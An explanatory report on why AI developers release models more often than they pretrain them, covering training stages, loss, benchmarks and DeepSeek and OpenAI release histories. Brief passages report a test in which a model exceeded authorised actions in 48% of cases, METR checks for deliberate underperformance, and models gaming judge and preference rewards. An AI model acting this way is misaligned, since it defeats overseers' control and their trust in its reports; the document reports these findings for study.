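# Why AI developers release models more often than they pretrain them, and what post-training and engineering contribute

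## How a language model is trained, tuned and released

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set these weights in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months and produces a base model. Further training turns the base model into a product that answers questions, writes software or operates a computer. Developers can repeat the later stages without repeating pretraining, and most new versions that customers use are made this way.

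### Pretraining

The weights start out random. The developer runs text through the network, typically trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training software compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the real text. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, then calculates which direction to adjust each weight to raise the probability of the correct token. The software adjusts every weight many times during the run.

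Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that training a model to predict text amounts to training a compressor, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text with the model's help. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that post-training techniques mostly harness an intelligence that the one simple process of pretraining has already produced.

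The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment. Checkpoints protect a long run against hardware failure. They also help make frequent releases affordable, because a developer can copy a checkpoint and train the copy further while keeping the original unchanged, so one pretraining run can serve as the starting point for any number of later models.

Developers of closed models rarely publish how long each stage of training takes, so outsiders mostly estimate limits from public dates. Gemini 4 was still in its pretraining run in July 2026, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. The independent tester Artificial Analysis covered the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September. If Argon came from that run, the rest of pretraining, all of the tuning and the safety tests together took less than three months.

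Customers rarely get the base model. Sean Goedecke (2025), a software engineer writing from public sources, gives two reasons in *Why AI labs offer so many different models*. The largest base models cost too much to serve, and an untuned model continues text in whatever way its training data makes likely, even if the result is harmful. Some developers do publish base models for researchers, but the second reason applies to every base model.

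### Pretraining loss

The usual gauge of a base model is its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity: the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token, in text that the developer kept out of training. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T,

where p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token t in view of the tokens before it. Lower is better.

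Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token and prediction starts after "I", the model has three tokens to predict. If it gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.25, the negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 0.223 and 1.386. The loss is their average, 0.768. (Greene uses base-2 logarithms, which would express this loss as 1.107 bits per token.) A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. No model can reach that on real text, because a writer could often have continued in several reasonable ways, and nobody knows exactly what the lowest achievable loss is.

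The example also shows why losses from different developers can't be compared. Suppose another model splits the same three words into two tokens and gives the whole phrase the same overall probability. The total loss is still 2.303, but the average per token is now 1.151, so the second model looks much worse even though it predicts the phrase equally well. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this problem within OpenAI's series of models, since the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

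OpenAI measures its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). On that set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). These losses mean GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric average probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. That difference looks small given the gap in capability between the two models. A plausible explanation is that most tokens in a program are easy for any decent model to predict, so the gains are concentrated in a small number of hard tokens and the average dilutes them.

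### Mid-training

In mid-training, the developer continues next-token prediction from a finished checkpoint, using more carefully chosen data such as recent text, very long documents, and extra mathematics and code. This usually takes days or weeks. All the weights can change, though usually in smaller steps than in pretraining. The result is still a base model, but it may handle longer inputs or have a later knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no information about the world. Some developers call it a new base model even though it builds on the old pretraining run, which makes outside accounts of who retrained what hard to reconcile.

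### Post-training

Post-training covers every change to the weights after pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three methods. Fine-tuning on examples trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on example answers, often written by people or a stronger model, so that it becomes likely to respond in the same form. In preference tuning, people or another model pick the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the kind they picked. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

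Post-training has changed quickly. Lambert traces it from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, which had three steps (training on examples, training a second model to predict human preferences, then RL against that second model), to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, which made large-scale RL on reasoning problems the central step. In 2026 several developers began training many specialist models from one starting point, each for its own field, and merging them into one. This suits frequent releases because a team can, at least in principle, improve the coding specialist without changing the others.

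Fine-tuning on examples can take hours or days. RL takes longer, partly because a single attempt at a task can be long. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart covering a million attempts from one day of a production run. The median attempt took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 for mathematics and science, and 93 for software engineering, where the model went through 249 rounds of acting and looking at the result. If a run needed 1,000 updates and each waited for a 93-minute attempt to finish, it would last about 65 days. Developers shorten this by starting new attempts before the old ones end, but a serious RL run on long tasks is no longer quick.

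Post-training also takes a lot of computing power. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their computing power. Pretraining's share fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training, including RL, rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and shares of a company's whole computing budget don't show the size of any one run. Even so, a developer that keeps the same base model for a year may spend most of that year's training budget on post-training.

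### Distillation

In distillation, one model, the teacher, supplies the training material for another, the student, and only the student's weights change. The student trains on text that the teacher generated, or on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible token, which carry more information than the text alone. If the teacher gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 and "coffee" 0.2, the student gets both numbers, whereas ordinary text would supply only the word that came next.

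The classic use of distillation is to make a cheap model out of an expensive one. Goedecke described the product ranges of early 2025 as a large base model that the public never used, with smaller models distilled from it at two or three price levels. He noted that a small model trained this way does much better than the same model trained directly on the original data. The 2026 method of merging specialists is also distillation, with the final model as the student and several teachers, one for each field. Neither use requires a new large pretraining run, and distillation typically takes days or weeks, depending on the size of the student.

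### Safety testing and serving

Before release, the developer tests the tuned model for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, which can take days to weeks. Testing does not change the weights, but after a bad result the developer returns the model to post-training or delays the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes one test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and testers watch whether it goes beyond what they authorised. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Outside groups also run some tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how the non-profit evaluator used automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance, and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how far the results could be trusted. Such testing recurs with each important release,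 whether or not the base model is new.

Serving, or inference, means running the finished weights on the developer's computers to answer requests. The weights no longer change, but other things can, including how long the model may reason before it answers, how many attempts it makes in parallel, what hardware it runs on, and the harness, the software that gives it tools and feeds it the results. Changing the effort setting alone can affect both score and cost. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scored 61 on the firm's index at its top setting, at $6.44 per task. One setting lower, it scored 60, the same as its sibling Gemini 4 Carbon, for less than $3.88. More effort does not always help. On GDP.pdf, one of the firm's tests, Neon scored 33.4% at the lower setting and 28.0% at the top one.

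### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss describes the base model. To compare finished products, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, and any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Wherever several models have taken the same benchmarks, the method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, so that success on hard benchmarks counts for more. The fit for each benchmark is an S-shaped logistic curve:

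expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium effort setting, at 150.

Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable because few benchmarks link the internal data to the public data.

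Pretraining loss and capability scores usually improve together over the years, but models with similar loss can have very different capability scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but AECI capability scores of 127 and 149. On the public index's scale, a gap of that size is about the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The difference arises partly because loss is defined for the raw pretrained model and does not depend on RL, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Any gains from RL therefore show up in the index but not in the loss. Written reasoning also contributes, because loss measures the model's immediate prediction of the next token, while a benchmark lets the model write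 out pages of reasoning before it answers.

Loss and ECI can also diverge because loss is an average over all tokens, which makes it a weak guide to how well a model predicts the particular tokens that decide whether an answer is right. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) warn that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a given task, and Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues against trusting perplexity blindly when choosing between models. ECI can mislead too, because developers know which benchmarks are popular and can tune for them. A jump in ECI with no change in loss may therefore reflect real new ability, skill at tests, or both.

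### Four kinds of release

All of this means that four quite different pieces of work can reach the market as "a new model".

| Kind of release | What the developer did | Pretraining loss | What outsiders may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Pretrained from random weights | Usually lower | New sizes and prices, broad gains |
| Refreshed base model | Mid-trained an existing base | May fall somewhat | A later knowledge cutoff |
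| New post-training on an old base | Repeated some or all of the tuning | Unchanged | Different behaviour and scores, same cutoff |
| Same weights, run differently | Changed effort, harness, hardware or price | Unchanged | Different speed or cost, sometimes different scores |

Some releases do not fit neatly into one row. A distilled model has its own weights, and if the developer trained it from scratch on a teacher's output, it is literally a new base model, though its ability comes from an older and larger training run. Announcements also tend to combine several kinds of work. OpenAI attributed GPT-6 Astra's gains to advances in pretraining, RL and alignment, but did not say how much each contributed. It updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, at the same time, and the 1.9-fold speed-up it reported on one web-browsing benchmark came from the model and the harness together.

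Matching losses are good evidence that a new model reuses an older model's base. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, as one would expect if the three shared a pretraining run. This isn't proof, since two separate runs could reach the same loss.

### What a buyer can infer from a version number

A higher version number normally means a later release in the same product line. Developers choose the number for marketing reasons, and it does not reliably show which of the four kinds of work produced the release. Zvi reads OpenAI's published losses as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a clear improvement starting with GPT-5.3. On his reading, the move to a new whole number with GPT-5 did not bring a markedly stronger base model, but the decimal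 step to GPT-5.3 did.

Some model names cover more than one thing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented GPT-5 as a unified system that answers some questions immediately and reasons longer over others, so two customers who both used GPT-5 may have received answers that took very different amounts of computation. In other cases the name stays the same while the underlying model changes. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode, improved in early 2026 because of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google's current names do not suggest an order. The programmer Simon Willison describes a Google chart that gives Carbon 60 points, Neon 61 and Hydrogen 54, with Neon cheaper than Carbon and Argon missing.

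A later version of a model can perform worse than an earlier one with the same name. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) records that the May version did worse than the March one on some evaluations, and that the June version made up those losses and improved well beyond them. Epoch AI includes the date when it lists the first version, as "Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)". A buyer who needs stable behaviour should likewise keep to one dated version and one effort setting, and test again when either changes.

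### How often developers release

In the autumn of 2026 the leading developers each released new models every few weeks, sometimes faster. Between 21 September and 6 October Artificial Analysis published articles on nine new general-purpose models from six developers. Six of the nine came from the three best-known companies within nine days: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. (These are article dates, which can be slightly later than the launches.) GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. GPT-6.2 Sol followed in mid-November, the third version of the product in about eight weeks.

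Google released Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, after Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app. It scored one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index. Frequent releases can coincide with delays to a company's most important model, as happened at Google over the summer. Fortune (2026) counted four releases of Flash, the fast and cheap Gemini line, in 106 days, while the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised for June, had still not appeared in early September.

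*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) lists 67 flagship releases from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between releases across the industry shrank from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of that drop, as Segreto notes, comes from more companies releasing models. The gaps for single developers are longer, but they shrank too. Anthropic's average gap went from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's went from 103 to 52 to 35. This is one person's tally, based on Segreto's own judgment of what counts as a flagship. It also treats models launched on the same day as a single release, so the total is lower than a count of every model name would be.

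These gaps don't measure training time, because teams work in parallel, often from a common checkpoint. Most of the work on GPT-6.1 Sol must have been complete before GPT-6 Sol went on sale. According to Segreto, releases have recently become more frequent partly because developers stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing them in smaller pieces as they were ready.

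## DeepSeek V3: a year of releases from one pretraining run

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that publishes its models' weights and long technical reports on how it trained them. Its V3 series is therefore the best documented case of many releases from one base model. The release list in its developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2026) shows eight releases from V3 on 26 December 2024 to V3.2 on 1 December 2025, or about one every seven weeks. All eight descend from the same pretraining run. DeepSeek's next model trained from random weights, V4, came out as a preview on 24 April 2026, 16 months after V3.

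| Release | Date | What DeepSeek trained | What it started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | Full pretraining, then brief post-training | Random weights |
| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | Fine-tuning and large-scale RL on reasoning | V3 base |
| V3-0324 | 25 Mar 2025 | New post-training | V3 base |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | More post-training on reasoning | V3 base |
| V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | 840 billion tokens of mid-training, new post-training | V3 base |
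| V3.1-Terminus | 22 Sep 2025 | Corrections in post-training | V3.1 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | 946 billion tokens of mid-training, then post-training | V3.1-Terminus base |
| V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | Much larger post-training | Mid-trained base of the V3.2-Exp design |

### What V3 cost to train

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. It uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which keeps the computation down. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours each stage of training took (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour).

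Pretraining DeepSeek V3 took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Context extension, a short round of mid-training that let the model handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, took another 119,000 GPU-hours, or 58 hours on the full cluster. Post-training took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which the full cluster could have completed in under two and a half hours. Pretraining therefore used more than 500 times as many GPU-hours as post-training.

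A team would probably tune a model like V3 on a few hundred chips for a day or so, after weeks of preparing examples and trying out settings. DeepSeek says its figures cover only the official training run and exclude earlier research and small-scale experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The total of $5.576 million is the GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It excludes salaries and any runs that DeepSeek abandoned before settling on the final design.

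DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning ability from a model in its R1 series, which it was already developing (it had released a preview, R1-Lite, in November 2024). The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training almost certainly also leave out the compute used to train that R1 model. V3's post-training therefore needed little compute partly because another project had already done the most compute-intensive work.

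### How GRPO works

R1 came out 25 days after V3. DeepSeek made it from V3's base model using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm it had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do on each question, then rewards the model for beating the prediction. The second network takes memory and computation. GRPO avoids this by having the model attempt the same question several times and comparing each attempt with the group's average. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL with GRPO raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already tuned on worked examples from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

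*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the procedure in full. For each question q:

1. The current model writes a group of G attempts, o₁ to o_G. For R1, G was 16.
2. A program scores each attempt, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The software turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt was than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

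where std is the standard deviation.

4. The software adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become likelier and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. On an easier problem with three correct attempts, each correct attempt gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the current model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

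The last step maximises this objective, averaged over many questions:

J(θ) = (1/G) × Σ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), summed over i = 1 to G.

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising ρᵢ for a good attempt increases the objective, but only up to a limit. With ε at 0.2, the correct attempt above contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so making it more than 20% likelier based on one batch brings no further gain. DeepSeek set a very loose limit for the first RL stage of R1, with ε at 10, because it found that a low ε discarded the learning signal from many tokens. The final term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty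 slowed the drift but did not limit how far the model could move over the whole run.

By *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek had stopped dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantage was just the reward minus the group's mean. The division had given extra weight to groups in which nearly all attempts succeeded or nearly all failed. Under the old formula, a lone success in 16 attempts had an advantage of 3.87, almost four times that of a success on a question the model gets right half the time. The new formula reduces these advantages to 0.94 and 0.5, so the first is less than twice the second.

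### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to the V3 base model, with no prior fine-tuning on examples, and called the result R1-Zero. It used fixed rules to reward the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. To check correctness, it compared mathematical results with known solutions and ran programs against test cases. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because it had found that, over a long training run, the model learns to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

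Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer as training went on, although no reward asked for length. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. (Whether RL of this kind teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable is a separate dispute.)

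R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages. It fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then ran RL with an added reward for keeping to one language, though this reward made the model slightly less accurate. Next it collected good answers from the model and fine-tuned on them along with other material, such as writing tasks. A second RL stage of 1,700 steps aimed to improve helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps of that stage, because the model learned to game them when trained on them for longer.

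In the paper's supplementary material, DeepSeek reports that all this took about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for roughly 101,000 of those hours, R1 for 41,000, and the preparation of fine-tuning data for the rest. The cluster that trained V3 could have done the work in three days. The figure again excludes research and failed runs. More importantly, it excludes the V3 base model, which had cost 18 times as much, so a company without a base of that quality could not have produced R1 for $294,000.

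### Updates to V3 and R1

V3-0324 and R1-0528 reused the V3 base and changed only the post-training. V3-0324 applied RL techniques from R1 to the ordinary chat model. R1-0528 put more computation into RL for the reasoning model, and DeepSeek reported that accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%, while the average reasoning per question rose from about 12,000 tokens to 23,000. Some of that gain therefore comes from longer reasoning, which costs customers more.

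For V3.1, released in August 2025, DeepSeek trained the original V3 base model further for the first time. It used another 840 billion tokens to make the model better with long documents. Training used inputs of up to 32,000 tokens for about the first 630 billion and up to 128,000 for the next 209 billion. V3.1 also combined the two product lines, so one set of weights could either answer directly like V3 or reason at length like R1.

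V3's pretraining needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, V3.1's mid-training on those 840 billion tokens would have taken about 151,000 GPU-hours, or three days on V3's cluster. But long inputs need more computation per token. V3's own context extension used 119,000 GPU-hours for only about 126 billion tokens, and at that rate V3.1's mid-training would have taken nearly 800,000 GPU-hours, or 16 days. The actual figure is probably in between, since three quarters of the tokens were in the shorter inputs. Either way, the run was substantial but far smaller than a new pretraining run.

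V3.1-Terminus followed a month later with small corrections, such as mixing Chinese and English less often. V3.2-Exp, released a week after that, was a bigger change. DeepSeek started from a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus and added sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long inputs. It first trained the new component on 2.1 billion tokens with the other weights frozen, then trained the whole model on 943.7 billion more. DeepSeek deliberately used the same post-training strategy as for V3.1-Terminus, so that any difference in quality would come from the new attention mechanism. It found no substantial loss on its benchmarks, and users on a public comparison site rated the two versions about equally.

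The result is a refreshed base model in the terms used here, although DeepSeek calls it a new one. The weights carried over through both rounds of mid-training, which together added just under 1.8 trillion tokens, or 12% of the number used to pretrain V3.

### V3.2: specialists distilled into one model

V3.2, the final release of the series, has the same architecture as V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek had concluded that open models did poorly on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little computation for post-training, so it concentrated on that stage.

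DeepSeek began by training separate specialists from the same base checkpoint. Six covered mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general tool use, agentic coding, and agentic search, and DeepSeek treated writing and general question-answering as further areas. It trained each specialist with its own large-scale RL. The specialists then wrote training examples in their own fields, and DeepSeek distilled them into the final model through text alone, by training it on the combined examples.

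The student was slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's field. DeepSeek closed the gap with a further stage of GRPO, which trained the model for thousands of steps on a mix of reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. The mix matters because a model trained on one kind of task after another tends to lose earlier skills as it gains later ones. For the agent tasks alone, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 software environments and 85,000 prompts.

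DeepSeek also used the same starting point for V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant trained only on reasoning, with a smaller penalty for long answers. It reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The standard V3.2, whose base model DeepSeek had first pretrained in 2024, performed about as well as GPT-5 on several reasoning benchmarks.

### How the balance shifted

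DeepSeek says V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. It doesn't give the budget in GPU-hours, but if "pretraining" means the original V3 run, the budget was more than 266,000 GPU-hours.

| Training | GPU-hours | Time on 2,048 chips | Share of V3 pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | 54 days | 100% |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | 2.4 days | 4.5% |
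| V3 post-training | about 5,000 | 2.4 hours | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero and R1 | about 147,000 | 3 days | 5.5% |
| V3.2 post-training | over 266,000 (estimate) | over 5.4 days | over 10% |

Going by the published figures, the cost of post-training rose more than fiftyfold between V3 and V3.2, but this overstates the increase because V3's figure leaves out the R1-series teacher. Most of the increase came with R1, within a month of V3's launch. V3.2's post-training then cost nearly twice as much as R1's, or more. Even at the end of the year, post-training cost DeepSeek much less than pretraining the model again would have, so it could afford to repeat the later stages every few weeks or months, even as each repetition became more expensive.

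### V4: a new base and on-policy distillation

In April 2026 DeepSeek replaced the V3 base model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models pretrained from random weights: V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights and 33 trillion training tokens, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights and 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro's pretraining took about three times as much computation as V3's, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token.

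Comparing the base models, before any tuning, gives some idea of what the new pretraining run contributed. The largest gains were in factual knowledge. On Simple-QA verified, a test of short factual questions, V3.2's base scored 28.3%, V4-Flash's 30.1% and V4-Pro's 55.2%. V4-Flash gained very little even though it was trained on almost as much text as V4-Pro, so model size matters for factual knowledge. Programming results were mixed, and on BigCodeBench V3.2's base scored 63.9%, higher than V4-Flash's 56.8% and V4-Pro's 59.2%.

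For post-training, DeepSeek kept the specialists and changed how it combined them. As before, it fine-tuned a specialist for each field and then trained it with GRPO. It dropped the final mixed RL stage, however, and merged the specialists by on-policy distillation. In V3.2 the teachers had written the text and the student had imitated it. In V4 the student writes its own answer, and at each token the software compares the student's probabilities with those of a teacher. Training minimises

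L(θ) = Σ wᵢ × D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ), summed over the teachers i = 1 to N,

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is teacher i, and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

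One advantage is that the student gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which may never occur in a text written by an expert teacher. It also gets much more feedback per attempt than in RL, because every token gets a correction, whereas GRPO gives one score to an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because the common shortcut of comparing only the token the student chose made training unstable. Storing more than 100,000 probabilities per token for every teacher would take far too much space, so the software stores a compact internal state for each token and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. DeepSeek says that this engineering and similar work on RL with long inputs substantially speed up its model release cycle.

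### Whether the pattern has begun again

At first DeepSeek updated V4 the way it had updated V3. On 31 July 2026 it replaced the preview of V4-Flash with V4-Flash-0731, which kept the same architecture and number of weights but had a new round of fine-tuning. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that V4-Flash's score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 40 to 50. The preview of V4-Pro, which is more than five times as large, had scored 44. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line environment, V4-Flash rose from 61.8% to 82.7%. DeepSeek did not explain what it had changed in the fine-tuning, so this case is less well documented than those of 2025. The full release of V4-Pro followed on 13 August, with what DeepSeek called major upgrades for agents.

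On 10 September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a new base model, although the name suggests a modest update like V3.1. It has a new architecture and 552 billion weights in its main network, and its pretraining run of 45 trillion tokens included images from the start. DeepSeek had kept the V3 base, with refreshes, for 16 months before V4, but it replaced V4-Flash's base after four and a half months. In the launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) also said that from 14 September it would send all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, a month after V4-Pro's full release.

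The post-training built more on earlier work. DeepSeek says that it used the same algorithms as for V4. It increased the number of teachers to more than 40 and focused on generating training tasks and environments, to which it credits essentially all the gains from post-training. The teachers can come from different stages of development and can have a different architecture from the student, so a specialist built on an old base can still train a new model. DeepSeek also merges checkpoints from parallel RL runs and starts the next round from the result, so it reuses checkpoints within RL as well.

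A rough comparison with V4-Pro suggests that this work mattered a great deal. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash is slightly ahead on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test (74.1% against 73.5%), and well behind on Simple-QA verified (42.3% against 55.2%). After post-training, it leads on software work, with 74.2% against 62.7% on DeepSWE and 30.0% against 11.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0. But the new base model may have contributed more than those academic tests show. DeepSeek also tested how well the base models predict its own internal documents, code and research material, and V4.1-Flash did best on every set. The results were measured in bits per byte of text so that differences in tokens don't distort them.

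DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October, five weeks after the original V4.1-Flash. It also put dates in the names of V3-0324 and V4-Flash-0731, which it made by retuning an existing base. It may have done the same here, but a name is weak evidence of how a company trained a model.

The evidence on the larger V4.1-Pro is weaker still. In November, *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reported that DeepSeek had begun testing it with some users. The report relied on a developer who ran a private set of 50 tasks on the model then available as V4-Pro. That model solved 32 of them, while the August version solved 24. But DeepSeek had already announced that requests for V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro launched, so the developer may have been testing V4.1-Flash.

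## OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2: when the base model changed and when it did not

OpenAI has published very little about its training runs since GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders had to guess which releases shared a base model. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, as part of a proposal for limits that AI companies could share. The losses settle some of those guesses. OpenAI almost certainly built its flagship models from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025 on one pretraining run. Over the following year it changed the base model several times.

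### OpenAI's loss chart

OpenAI's staff had used the company's own code as a test before. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI researchers, quotes them calling the internal codebase their best held-out data, because they know it is not on the internet. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). Pachocki is therefore unlikely to have picked the test to make the 2026 models look good.

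The table covers 11 of the 13 models. The three-decimal losses and Anthropic's AECI scores appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, the table gives Zvi's reading of the chart.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
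| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Sep 2024 (preview) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | little different from GPT-4 | – |
| GPT-5.3 | Feb 2026 | start of a clear fall | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | similar to GPT-4.5 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | Nov 2026 (unreleased) | 0.732 | – |

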